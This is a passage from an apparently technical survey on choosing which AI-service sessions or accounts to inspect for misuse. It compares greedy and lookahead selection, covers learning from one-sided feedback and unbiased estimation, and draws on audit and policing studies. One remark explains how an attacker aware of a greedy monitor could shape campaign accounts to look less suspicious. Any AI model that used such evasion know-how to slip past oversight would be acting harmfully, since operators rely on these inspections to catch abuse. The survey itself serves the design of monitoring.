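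Reacting to earlier results can be far more valuable when the results are related. Suppose a thief took over an account at some point in a series of 1,023 stored sessions, and an inspection shows whether the owner or the thief was using it. Checking the middle session, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, finds the takeover in ten inspections. A single batch has to include all 1,023 sessions to be sure of finding it. Two batches can find it with 62 inspections, by checking 31 evenly spaced sessions and then the 31 sessions in the gap where the user changed.

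For a pool of $n$ items and a budget of $k$ inspections, Esfandiari and colleagues designed a policy that comes arbitrarily close to the 63% guarantee with a number of batches proportional to $\log n\times\log k$. No policy can guarantee a constant fraction if its number of batches grows more slowly than $\log n$. These are growth rates with unspecified constants, so an operator cannot use them to determine whether five batches or fifty would be enough.

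The policy chooses the size of each batch as it goes. If the batch size is instead fixed at $r$, the worst-case loss grows almost in proportion to $r$. A team that always reviews transcripts in batches of 100, without looking at any results until a batch is finished, therefore has no useful general guarantee, although it may do well if the results are nearly independent.

### When returns only roughly diminish

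Sometimes one result makes another inspection more valuable. Suppose that exactly one of two transcripts contains a leaked password, with equal probability. Inspecting either has an expected gain of 0.5, but if the first is clean, the expected gain from the second rises to 1, so the gain is not adaptive submodular.

Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, measure how far a problem departs from diminishing returns with the adaptive submodularity ratio,

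$$\gamma=\min_{\psi,\,\pi}\;\frac{\sum_e P(\pi\text{ picks }e\mid\psi)\,\Delta(e\mid\psi)}{\Delta(\pi\mid\psi)}.$$

The minimum is over possible results $\psi$ and policies $\pi$ with at most $k$ further inspections. The denominator is the policy's average gain. The numerator is the same average, but with each inspection counted at what it would gain now, before any further results. The ratio is at most 1, and it equals 1 for all results and budgets exactly when the gain is adaptive submodular.

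The greedy policy then achieves at least $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the optimum. Only the second step of the earlier proof changes. The best available item now has an expected gain of at least $\gamma/k$ times what the best policy would add, so each pick closes at least that share of the gap.

In the leaked password example, the policy that inspects the second transcript only if the first is clean always finds the password, so the denominator is 1. The first inspection contributes 0.5 to the numerator, and the second contributes 0.25 because it happens only half the time. The ratio is therefore 0.75, which gives a guarantee of 53%. If the password is equally likely to be in any of $k$ transcripts, the ratio is $(k+1)/2k$, which is always above one half.

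Fujii and Sakaue proved that this is the worst case for a broad class of coverage problems. They modeled advertisements that reach customers, but advertisements can stand for transcripts and customers for harm patterns. The greedy policy then guarantees at least 39% of the best expected coverage if the patterns are independent of each other, even when a single pattern's appearances across transcripts are correlated in any way.

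This relaxes the assumption that inspections have independent results, but the remaining condition may also fail. An account that runs scams might be more likely to write malware, so finding one pattern would raise the probability of the other. The ratio can also fall to zero, for instance when two pieces of evidence are informative only together.

### Checking for diminishing returns

An operator can test whether its model is adaptive submodular by replaying past inspections. After each recorded result, the operator recomputes the expected gain of every item not yet inspected. If any gain rises, the model is not adaptive submodular. In the password example, the gain rises from 0.5 to 1 after the first clean transcript. A count of harmful transcripts can also fail this test when finding one makes others more likely. A replay in which no gain rises is encouraging, but gains could still rise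 after combinations of results that have not yet occurred.

The replay tests only the operator's probabilities. If the model assumes that all results are independent, one transcript's result never changes another's probability, so the model passes for any coverage goal, even if the real results are strongly related.

The operator must therefore also test independence on a random sample of inspected transcripts. If a pattern appears in 2% of them and transcripts are independent, both members of a random pair should show it about 0.04% of the time. A much higher rate among pairs from the same account means that results within accounts are related. Treating each account as a single item can then remove this dependence, as long as different accounts remain independent. Accounts differ in length, so inspecting them uses different amounts of the budget, and the operator should rank them by gain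 per unit of budget.

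## When can greedy selection be arbitrarily worse than the best?

The 63% guarantee assumes that no result makes another inspection more valuable. That assumption fails even for the simple goal of finding as many harmful accounts as possible with a fixed number of inspections. If harmful accounts come in groups, finding one makes the rest of its group more valuable to inspect. A greedy rule can then find an arbitrarily small fraction of what the best policy finds.

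Machine-learning researchers call this problem active search. They have studied it mainly as a way to find drugs, materials and research papers in large databases, and no published study has tested their methods on the accounts of an AI service.

Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, start with a fixed pool of items. Inspecting an item reveals, without error, whether it is a target. Under their probability model, one result can change the probability that other items are targets. The greedy rule inspects the item most likely to be a target, which is optimal when only one inspection remains.

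Greedy selection can do worse than the best policy even with only two inspections left. Suppose two accounts have the same owner, so that both are harmful (with probability 20%) or both are benign. A third, unrelated account is harmful with probability 25%. The greedy rule inspects the third account and then one of the pair, finding 0.45 harmful accounts on average. A better policy inspects one of the pair first, then the other if the first is harmful or the third account if it is benign, finding 0.60 on average.

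### Looking a few steps ahead

A monitor can try to avoid such mistakes by looking further ahead. An $\ell$-step lookahead rule plans as if only $\ell$ inspections remained, makes the first one, and then plans again. The greedy rule is the case $\ell=1$. Garnett and colleagues proved that a longer lookahead can beat a shorter one by any factor, however long the shorter one is.

Suppose a monitor has 100 inspections. The pool contains 100 groups of 100 accounts, and each group has a 1% chance of being a campaign, in which case all its accounts are harmful. There are also 100 unrelated accounts, each harmful with probability 2%. The greedy rule inspects only the unrelated accounts and finds 2 harmful ones on average. A monitor could instead inspect one account per group until it finds a campaign, and then work through that campaign. It would find an average of

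$$\sum_{i=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^{\,i}\big)\approx 37.2,$$

where each term is the probability that the monitor has found a campaign by inspection $i$.

A two-step lookahead still chooses the unrelated accounts, because they yield 0.0400 expected harmful accounts against 0.0398 for starting with a group. A three-step lookahead chooses the groups. But it fails too if we replace each unrelated account with a group of three accounts that has a 2% chance of being a campaign. The rule counts at most three inspections, so it treats a group of three like a group of 100 and chooses the groups with the higher probability. It then finds about 5.7 harmful accounts on average. Any fixed lookahead fails in the same way if the small groups are as large as the number of steps it plans. With lower probabilities and larger budgets, the ratio between the best policy's result and the rule's can be made arbitrarily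 large.

Long lookahead is also slow, because the work grows like $(2n)^\ell$ for $n$ items and $\ell$ steps. For a network of about 38,000 papers, Garnett and colleagues estimated that choosing one item with a three-step lookahead would take 146 days. By discarding items that could not be the best choice, they cut this to 15 seconds, and a four-step lookahead took about 12 minutes.

### Why no fast algorithm can promise a constant factor

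*Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2017) proves that no polynomial-time policy for active search, greedy or not, can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum. The proof uses pools in which a few uninteresting items encode the location of a large cluster of targets.

In a small version with accounts, the monitor has 20 inspections. The pool has 100 numbered groups of 50 accounts, and exactly one group contains a campaign. The pool also has 1,000 unrelated accounts, each harmful with probability 2%, and two benign relay accounts. Inspecting each relay account reveals a random two-digit number, and the last two digits of the two numbers' sum give the campaign's group number.

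| Policy | Expected harmful accounts found |
|---|---|
| Greedy: inspect unrelated accounts | 0.4 |
| Inspect one account per group until the campaign turns up | 2.1 |
| Inspect both relay accounts, then the campaign | 18 |

After the monitor inspects one relay account, every group still has a 1% chance of being the campaign, so the result seems worthless. The monitor then learns which group is the campaign by inspecting the second relay account.

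A computer could find this pair by using the model to calculate how hypothetical results for each pair of accounts would change the other probabilities. There are about 18 million pairs, so this is feasible. If the group number were instead the sum of ten accounts' numbers, there would be more than $10^{31}$ combinations to try.

The full construction has no visible relay accounts, and inspections reveal only whether an account is harmful. Nguyen and Garnett (2023), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, give a version with a size parameter $m$:

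1. The pool has $16^m$ accounts, and the monitor has $2^{m+1}$ inspections.
2. There are $4^m$ groups, each as large as the budget. Exactly one is a campaign.
3. A secret set of $2^m$ accounts encodes the campaign's location as $2m$ bits.
4. Each bit depends on $m$ smaller bits and equals 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing all but one of the smaller bits reveals nothing.
5. A smaller bit equals 1 if at least one account in a small subset of the secret set is harmful. This keeps the bit at 50% even though each account is unlikely to be harmful.
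6. All remaining accounts are decoys, with the same probability of harm as the secret accounts but no connection to anything else.

With unlimited computing time, a policy can test every combination of $m$ accounts in the model and find the secret set before it inspects anything. It then uses half its budget on the secret set and half on the campaign. A fast algorithm can test only a tiny share of the combinations, and its chance of including enough secret accounts approaches zero as $m$ grows, so it can only inspect decoys and guess randomly among the groups.

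The theorem assumes that the algorithm can only query the model for one item's probability at a time, given hypothetical results for fewer items than the budget allows. The proof counts these queries, so it does not depend on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The theorem does not cover an operator who built the model and can read directly from it which accounts are linked.

### Complementary evidence

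In all these examples, the result of one inspection raises the value of another. The extreme case is complementary evidence, where two inspections are decisive together but neither has any value without the other.

Suppose a monitor wants to know whether someone has stolen an account. One record shows the country of the last login and another the country of the payment card. Each is equally likely to be France or Spain, and the account is stolen exactly when they differ. Either record alone leaves the probability of theft at 50%, while both together settle it. Measured in bits, where one bit settles a fifty-fifty question, the gains are:

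| Records already read | Gain from reading the login record |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Payment record | 1 |

The gain rises from 0 to 1, so returns do not diminish, and even the weaker guarantee based on the adaptive submodularity ratio falls to zero. If reading a record takes any effort, a greedy rule selects neither record.

Milder forms occur in ordinary models. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) shows that diminishing returns can fail even when the quantity of interest is a sum of independent, normally distributed parts plus noise. With two parts of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.1, observing the first part gives 0.47 bits about the total, and then observing the second gives another 1.73.

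Bingham also proves that diminishing returns hold if the observations are independent once the hidden state is known, as when several detectors make unrelated errors about the same account. This result applies to sets of inspections chosen in advance. If the monitor chooses each inspection after seeing the earlier results, a later inspection can still be more informative than an earlier one. For example, when the monitor's belief is 1%, an inspection with 90% accuracy gives 0.025 bits of information. If that inspection produces a flag, the belief rises to 8%, and another such inspection gives 0.18 bits.

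When evidence is complementary, how far a greedy rule falls short of the best policy can depend on the budget. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) describes a case where one item indicates which of the others matters. Suppose ten logs each give a yes or no at random, and a configuration file shows which log has the true answer. The file alone reveals nothing about the answer, so a greedy rule reads a log first and the file second. With two inspections, it gets the answer right 55% of the time, while reading the file and then the log it indicates gives 100%. With three inspections, the greedy rule can also read the indicated log, so it is always right too.

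One remedy is to score pairs of items as well as single ones. Li, Bouma and Dhali (2026), in *When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?*, tested this on artificial data containing a pair of measurements that were informative only together. When the budget covered both, their method was 7.7 percentage points more accurate than the average of three alternatives. When the budget covered only the one that used more of it, the method was 5.7 points less accurate, because it usually acquired one measurement without enough budget left for the other. Excluding pairs that exceeded the budget removed this loss.

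*A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to score each item by what it would add if the monitor already knew all the others. The login and payment records then each score one full bit. But this score ignores costs, and two copies of the same decisive record would each score zero because neither adds anything once the other is known.

### A greedy rule that takes the budget into account

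Although they proved that no fast policy has a constant-factor guarantee, Jiang and colleagues also proposed one that works well in practice, efficient nonmyopic search (ENS). It assumes that after the next inspection the monitor will make all its remaining ones at once, in a single batch. The best such batch is simply the items with the highest probabilities. With $r$ inspections left, the score of item $x$ is

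$$\Pr(x\text{ is a target})+E\big[\text{sum of the } r-1 \text{ highest probabilities after the result for } x\big].$$

The first term is the greedy score. The second is larger for inspections that could reveal many likely targets, and it shrinks as the budget runs out. The two terms together give the optimal choice for the last two inspections. They also give it earlier if the remaining items would be independent of each other after the next result.

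In the pool with 100 groups of 100 accounts, an unrelated account initially scores $0.02+99\times0.02=2.00$. An account in a group scores $0.01+0.01\times99+0.99\times99\times0.02=2.96$, because a hit would reveal 99 more harmful accounts. ENS therefore searches the groups. If it has not found a campaign when two inspections remain, it switches to unrelated accounts. ENS finds about 37 harmful accounts, and the greedy rule finds 2.

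ENS does not solve the relay example. Inspecting one relay account changes no other probability, so a relay account scores lower than an unrelated account. ENS instead inspects one account per group and finds about 2.1 of a possible 18. Its score accounts for the chance that one result may reveal a whole group, but it misses the value of two results that may be useful only together.

Jiang and colleagues tested ENS on three kinds of data, starting each search with one known target. The first was a network of 39,788 computer science papers, where the targets were the 5.5% from one machine-learning conference. The second was a database of 118,678 alloys, of which 4% can form metallic glass. The third was a set of 120 drug-discovery tasks, each with about 100,000 compounds and two alternative chemical descriptions, ECFP4 and GpiDAPH3.

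| Data | Inspections | Targets found, greedy | Targets found, ENS | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 100 | 25.5 | 30.7 | 20% |
| Papers | 500 | 141 | 189 | 34% |
| Papers | 900 | 273 | 308 | 13% |
| Alloys | 500 | 450 | 466 | 4% |
| Drugs, ECFP4 | 500 | 289 | 303 | 5% |
| Drugs, GpiDAPH3 | 500 | 255 | 276 | 8% |

ENS explores first and collects later. In the search for papers with 500 inspections, it was behind the greedy rule for about the first 80. After 100 inspections, a search planned for 900 had found 25.9 papers, while one planned for 100 had found 30.7. An operator that might have to stop early should therefore have ENS plan for the smaller budget.

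ENS also helps when a team inspects in batches. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to choose whole batches. On ten of the drug tasks with 500 inspections, ENS found 281 targets in batches of 50. The greedy rule found 240 in batches of 50, and 270 even when each inspection was chosen using all earlier results.

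### Variety, cheap tests and learned policies

An operator may care more about finding different kinds of abuse than about the total number of harmful accounts. Nguyen and Garnett gave each further target of the same kind a smaller reward, proportional to the increase in $\log(1+\text{number found})$. These diminishing rewards don't restore the 63% guarantee. The hardness theorem still holds because each find can raise the probability that other accounts are harmful.

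On drug tasks with nine kinds of target, the version of ENS for this goal scored 23.4, a greedy rule with the same goal scored 19.1, and ordinary ENS scored 13.8. Ordinary ENS found more targets in total, 415 compared with 269, but they were less varied. The choice of goal can therefore matter more than the choice between greedy and nonmyopic search.

*Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (Nguyen, Modiri and Garnett, 2021) adds a cheap, noisy test that runs alongside the costly one. The hardness theorem still holds, even if the cheap test is perfect, unless the number of cheap tests per costly one grows exponentially with the budget. In drug searches with 300 costly tests, ENS found 218 targets. With five cheap tests added for each costly one, an extended version of ENS found 250, and a simple rule that used the costly test greedily and the cheap one on the most uncertain items found 237.

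The gains would probably be smaller in monitoring. The simulated cheap test missed 10% of targets, and only 10% of its positive results were wrong. Targets made up about 0.5% of the pool. At that rate, about 92% of the sessions flagged by the misuse probe from the first section would be false positives.

For very large pools, even ENS is slow. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett, 2024) trained a small neural network to imitate ENS's choices on artificial problems. In a search for clothing images from three categories, with 100 inspections, the network found 86 targets, ENS 88 and the greedy rule 52. In a pool of 6.7 million compounds, the network found 40 targets and the greedy rule 37, a difference smaller than the standard error of either average. Each choice took the network about 37 minutes, compared with an estimated 10 hours for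 ENS.

More recent work uses experimental results to learn the value of future discoveries. *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions* (2026) searches for genetic changes with a desired effect. It adds a network's estimate of later discoveries to each candidate's probability of success.

### How much the worst cases matter in ordinary traffic

The construction behind the hardness theorem makes greedy selection far worse than the best policy only when the pool is enormous, so no operator will encounter it by accident. In Nguyen and Garnett's version with $m=8$, the pool has 4.3 billion accounts, and the greedy rule still finds about 45% as many harmful ones as a policy that is given the secret set. With $m=16$, that figure falls to about 1%, but the pool has 18 quintillion accounts.

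The lookahead failure is a more realistic concern, because the example with 100 groups needs only 10,100 accounts. The failure requires each account in a campaign to look slightly less suspicious than unrelated accounts, and an attacker who knows that the monitor is greedy could arrange this.

On the real datasets, the greedy rule did far better than in these constructions. It found between 59% (clothing images) and 98% (alloys) as many targets as ENS. But nobody knows the optimum for these tasks, so both rules could be missing hidden structure like that in the relay example.

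Strongly complementary evidence also seems uncommon in the data studied so far. In hospital records, Li and colleagues found that 51 of 351 pairs of measurements appeared to carry extra information together, and 36 of them did so again in a second group of patients. But the strongest pair in the full data carried only 0.013 bits of this extra information, and scoring pairs added little on most of their real datasets. Bingham solved 4,000 small problems exactly and found that a greedy rule with a penalty for each measurement did almost as well as the best solution.

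The limited evidence from tests of AI systems is consistent with this. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) compared strategies for finding the highest-impact failures using 50 of 824 trials. Four strategies that adapted to earlier results achieved 66% to 86% of what was possible with full knowledge of the results, while spreading the trials evenly achieved 25%.

Planning ahead relies more heavily on the model, and Jiang and colleagues warn in their 2018 paper that it might hurt if the model is wrong. Suppose the 100 groups in the campaign example do not exist, and their accounts are unrelated and each harmful with probability 1%. ENS would then find about 1 harmful account, while the greedy rule would find 2. But ENS finds 35 extra accounts if the groups are real, so searching the groups is worthwhile even if the operator thinks there is only a 3% chance that they exist.

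## What happens when harm rates must be learned from the inspections themselves?

Almost all the guarantees so far assume that the monitor knows how often accounts turn harmful and how often each detector makes mistakes. In practice, an operator has to estimate these rates, and much of the evidence comes from the interactions it chose to inspect. Small errors in the estimates may do little damage, but a greedy rule can lead the operator to skip the inspections that would show an estimate is wrong.

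### When the model is slightly wrong

Krishnamurthy (2012), in *When to look at a noisy Markov chain in sequential decision making*, bounds the effect of model errors for a monitor that decides when to look at an account again. Let $\mu$ be the policy that would be optimal if the assumed model $\theta$ were true, and let $J_\mu(\theta)$ and $J_\mu(\bar\theta)$ be its expected costs under the assumed model and the true one. Then

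$$\big|J_\mu(\theta)-J_\mu(\bar\theta)\big|\;\le\;f\,\frac{\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert}{1-\rho}.$$

Here $f$ is the penalty for a false alarm. For each starting state and interval, the two models give probabilities to every combination of next state and reading, and the differences between those probabilities are added up. The distance $\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert$ is the largest of these sums. The term $1-\rho$ is a lower limit on the chance that any given look ends in an alarm. It appears because errors accumulate until the alarm.

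The cost therefore changes at most in proportion to the model error, but the constant can be very large. In the earlier example with normally distributed readings and a false-alarm cost of 17, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1.1 and the operator assumes 1. The distance is then at most 0.13. (The paper's formula for this case gives half as much, because it uses a ratio of standard deviations where it needs a ratio of variances.) But the lower limit on the chance of an alarm must hold even for an account that was certainly benign one period ago. For such an account, the chance is below one in 500,000, so the bound exceeds a million, although the optimal cost under the assumed model is at most 7.23.

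The theorem also compares one policy under two models, while an operator wants to know how much it loses by not using the best policy for the true model. Under the assumed model, $\mu$ does at least as well as the truly optimal policy, so applying the bound to each policy shows that $\mu$'s loss under the true model is at most the sum of the two bounds. To use this result, the operator still needs to know how far its model is from the truth, and it can't measure that for traffic it never inspects.

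### An estimate that never corrects itself

Suppose an operator divides its accounts into two segments. Inspections would find harm in 2% of accounts in segment A and 5% in segment B, but the operator doesn't know these rates. It inspects 50 accounts from each segment, then always inspects the segment with the higher observed rate.

If the first sample contains one harmful account from A and none from B, the observed rates are 2% and 0%. The greedy rule then inspects only A. A's observed rate may fall, but it can't reach zero, so B never gets another inspection. Every 1,000 inspections of A find about 20 harmful accounts, whereas inspecting B would have found about 50.

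A sample of 50 from B contains no harmful account 7.7% of the time, so this result is not rare. Only underestimates can become permanent. If the observed rate in B were 10%, it would lead to more inspections there, which would bring the estimate down to 5%.

A larger first sample helps. With 200 inspections of B, the chance that B's observed harm rate is below 2% falls to about 1%. But if both harm rates were a hundred times lower, the same protection would require 20,000 inspections.

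### Learning from one-sided feedback

Computer scientists study this kind of learning as "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a toy problem about a packaging plant, where a learner sees each apple and decides whether to taste it. The learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. The paper also names spam filtering and network traffic as applications. For a monitor, tasting is inspecting, and a mistake is either inspecting a benign item or letting a harmful one pass uninspected.

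An operator can make many more mistakes when it learns the truth only about the transcripts it inspects. Suppose it has 10,000 transcripts, with 100 identical ones of each of 100 types, and at most one type is harmful. If it learned the truth about every transcript after deciding whether to inspect it, it could treat everything as benign until the first harmful one appeared, and make at most one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it must inspect a transcript of each type to rule out harm, which can waste 100 inspections. If it skips a type, it risks missing 100 harmful transcripts. Whatever strategy it uses, its expected number of mistakes is at least 50 in the worst case.

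The number of mistakes here grows with the square root of the number of transcripts. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Apple Tasting* that this rate is typical of one-sided feedback. When some rule in the learner's list of candidates is always right and items arrive in a given order, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ items either stays constant or grows like $\sqrt T$ or $T$, depending on the list. The $\sqrt T$ rate does not occur with full feedback.

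An operator searching stored traffic can choose the order in which it considers items. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, found that this adds a fourth possible growth rate, in which mistakes keep growing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. The example with 100 types stays in the square-root class even when the operator chooses the order. If no candidate rule is always right, the mistakes beyond those of the best candidate grow either roughly like the square root of the number of items or in proportion to it.

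### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Police forces face the same problem when they use past crime records to decide where to patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple model with one officer and two neighbourhoods. Each day the officer visits a neighbourhood with probability equal to its share of the recorded crimes, and adds any crime discovered there to the records.

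If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the officer ends up going only to the second. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of visits depends on chance and on the initial records. If each neighbourhood starts with one record, every split between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

This officer chooses neighbourhoods at random, not greedily, so randomness alone does not prevent the loop if the records are not adjusted for how often each place was visited. In the 10% and 11% case, the officer ends up where a visit finds the most crime, which would be fine for a monitor used only to catch harm. But anyone who read the records as a measure of crime would conclude that almost all of it happens in one neighbourhood.

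Ensign and colleagues also simulated the model with drug-crime data from Oakland, California. In one pair of areas, the first had 56.7% of the crime, but the simulated patrols converged on sending the officer there every day. Reports from residents reduce this error because they do not depend on patrols. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the model's formula gives the first area about 60% of the visits. Reports from users or outside researchers could do the same for an AI service, if they reflect the true harm rates.

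The proposed correction discards some of the discovered crimes. If the officer goes to one area 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes discovered in the first area and 10% of those discovered in the second. The records then converge to the true ratio of crime rates. An operator could instead keep all its data and weight each finding, as survey statisticians do.

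### When greedy learning needs no deliberate exploration

Deliberately inspecting interactions that look harmless takes reviewers' time and intrudes on innocent users. In some settings, a greedy rule learns well enough without these inspections.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, studied a decision maker that sees the features $X$ of each new case, picks one of two actions, and learns only that action's reward. Each action's average reward is a linear function of the features, with unknown coefficients. The greedy rule picks the action with the higher estimated reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with someone who knows the coefficients.

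The key condition is covariate diversity. For some $\lambda_0>0$ and every vector $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(E\big[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf 1\{X^{\top}u\ge 0\}\big]\Big)\ge\lambda_0,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. This means that if any linear score splits the cases into two groups, the cases in each group still vary in every direction. Whatever the current estimates are, each action then gets cases varied enough to correct them. Under this condition and some standard ones, the greedy rule's regret grows only like $\log T$ over $T$ cases, which is the best possible rate.

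Most harm models would fail this condition because they include a base rate, which is a feature that equals 1 in every case. A vector $u$ that puts −1 on this feature and 0 on the others therefore leaves one group empty. The two-segment example is an extreme case, with a base rate for each segment and no other features. Monitoring also differs in that one of the two actions, letting an interaction pass, reveals nothing.

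Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, come closer to a monitor that picks one interaction from several. An adversary chooses the features of every option, and nature then adds a little random noise to each. The result depends on how many models the learner has to fit:

- If one set of coefficients applies to all options, the greedy rule needs no initial data. Its regret grows like $\sqrt T$, so the average loss per choice approaches zero. Halving the noise makes the bound four times as large.
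- If each option has its own coefficients, the rule needs some initial observations of every option. The number required does not grow with $T$. Without them, there are simple cases in which the rule keeps losing at a constant rate with a probability that does not shrink over time.

Operators that score all their accounts with one shared model therefore have more reason to trust greedy learning than operators that estimate a separate harm rate for each segment. Neither theorem covers kinds of harm that the features do not describe.

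The greedy rule also does well in experiments. Bastani and colleagues cite a study by Bietti and others in which it beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets. For operators that can't tell in advance whether the greedy rule will work, Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm called Greedy-First. It starts greedily, tests whether the data on each action are varied enough for its estimates to converge at the expected rate, and explores only if the test fails. Its regret grows at the best possible rate even without the diversity condition.

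### Catching harm and measuring it

An operator also needs to know how common harm is, for instance when deciding how many reviewers to hire or whether a new safeguard works. Inspections aimed at the most suspicious traffic are poor evidence of the overall rate. In the first section's example, a probe flagged 5,529 of 100,000 sessions, including 94 of the 100 harmful ones, so an operator that inspected only flagged sessions would find harm at 17 times the true rate.

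Inverse-probability weighting corrects this, provided that every session has a known, positive chance of inspection. If session $i$ has inspection probability $\pi_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when it is harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of harmful sessions is

$$\hat N=\sum_{i\ \text{inspected}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

A harmful session adds $1/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, so it adds 1 on average, and the estimate is unbiased. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

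Suppose the operator moves 200 of its 1,000 inspections to unflagged sessions and picks sessions at random within each group. Each harmful session found then counts as 6.9 sessions if it was flagged and 472 if it was not. The table compares this plan with two others, assuming inspections are always accurate. The last column adds 100 harmful sessions of a new kind that the probe never flags.

| Plan for 1,000 inspections | Harmful sessions found | Average estimate (truth: 100) | Standard error | Average estimate with the new kind (truth: 200) |
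|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged | 17.0 | 94 | 21 | 94 |
| 800 flagged, 200 unflagged | 13.6 | 100 | 58 | 200 |
| All at random | 1.0 | 100 | 99 | 200 |

The random share reduces the operator's catches by a fifth. As long as the probe works well, the random share also makes the estimate less precise, because a single harmful session among the unflagged ones adds 472 to the total. But the operator would never learn about the new kind of harm without it. The last column shows that, with the random share, the first such session turns up after about five batches of 1,000 inspections on average.

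Once the operator has an example of each kind of harm, they can switch to a greedy search. In *Active Covering*, Jiang and Rostamizadeh (2021) analyse a method for finding all the positive items in a pool, and name moderating abusive content as one use. The method inspects a random sample, then repeatedly inspects the uninspected item closest to any positive found so far. It wastes fewer inspections than ranking the whole pool once by distance to the positives in the first sample.

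The theorem requires a random sample large enough to include a positive from every separate cluster, since the greedy stage could otherwise make many inspections before reaching a cluster it has no example of. This sample must be large when harm is rare. If one session in a thousand is harmful and the harm falls into five equally common clusters, it takes about 23,000 random inspections to have a 95% chance of finding an example from every cluster.

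### Measured trade-offs in tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the same two goals. It audits suspicious tax returns to recover money and a random sample to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

The study used random audits from 2006 to 2014, in which the correct tax was known for every return. In each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received the results a year later. The choices were random for the first two years. After that, a model predicted the underpayment on each return.

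Besides greedy selection and a version with 10% random audits, they tested a new method called adaptive bin sampling (ABS). It groups returns by predicted underpayment, picks a group at random, favoring groups with larger predictions, and then picks a random return from that group. Every return has a known chance of being audited, so weighting each audited return by the inverse of that chance gives an unbiased estimate of average underpayment. In the table, bias and spread are percentages of the true average underpayment, and the last column gives the share of audits that found less than $200.

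| Selection rule | Revenue found | Bias | Spread | Under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random part | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| ABS, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| ABS, set for lower spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

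The greedy rule found the most revenue, but only its lead over fully random selection exceeded the margin of error. Its estimate of unpaid tax was the most biased. Choosing 10% of audits at random removed more than half of that bias and reduced revenue by about 5%.

Henderson and colleagues favour ABS because public agencies need provably unbiased estimates. However, the 10% random share with a model-based estimate had the lowest total error, combining bias and spread, at about 10%, compared with 15% for fully random audits and 25% or more for ABS. The argument for ABS is that an operator can't detect the bias of a model-based estimate in its own data, and averaging over many periods reduces spread but not bias.

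The greedy rule had favourable conditions in this test. It began with two years of random data, and the mix of returns changed every year. Henderson and colleagues warn that greedy selection may explore too little in a larger population. The random audits also found underpayment of at least $200 in 47% of cases, a far higher share of positives than a random sample of AI traffic would contain.

### Deciding where human labels go

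An operator can also combine a few human judgments with a model's judgments of all the traffic, using a method called prediction-powered inference. The operator averages the model's judgments, then corrects that average by the average gap between human and model judgments on a small random sample. The correction removes the model's bias, however inaccurate the model is. With a better model, the gap varies less, so the operator needs fewer human labels.

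Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how to divide human labels among many such estimates. For task $q$, let $A_q$ be the variance that remains after the best use of the model's judgments, $n_q$ the number of labels so far, $w_q$ the task's importance and $c_q$ the cost of a label. The next label reduces the total weighted error per unit of cost by about

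$$\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q\,n_q^2}.$$

If the operator knows every $A_q$, always labelling the task with the highest value is nearly optimal. With two equally important tasks, equal costs and variances of 4 and 1, this greedy rule gives the first task twice as many labels as the second. When the operator must estimate $A_q$ from the same labels, the greedy rule can neglect a task whose early estimate was too low by chance, as it neglected segment B.

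The remedy is to add a bonus to each estimated variance, with larger bonuses for tasks with fewer labels. In simulations with 100 tasks and 2,000 labels, this rule's expected error was 3.4% higher than that of an allocation based on the true variances. The excess was 9.0% for a greedy rule with a shrinking share of random choices and 36.4% for equal allocation.

The gains were smaller on real data from a survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, where a language model predicted each person's answers. The new rule needed at most 4.5% fewer labels than equal allocation to reach the same accuracy. Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, equal allocation was more accurate.

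Most of the problems in the survey came from yes-or-no questions. If nearly all the early answers to a question happened to be the same, its estimated variance fell, and the rule stopped selecting it while the estimate was still wrong. A larger bonus reduced this problem. It may be worse in monitoring, because whether an interaction is harmful is a yes-or-no question and the answer is very rarely yes.

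### Detecting when a deployed model gets worse

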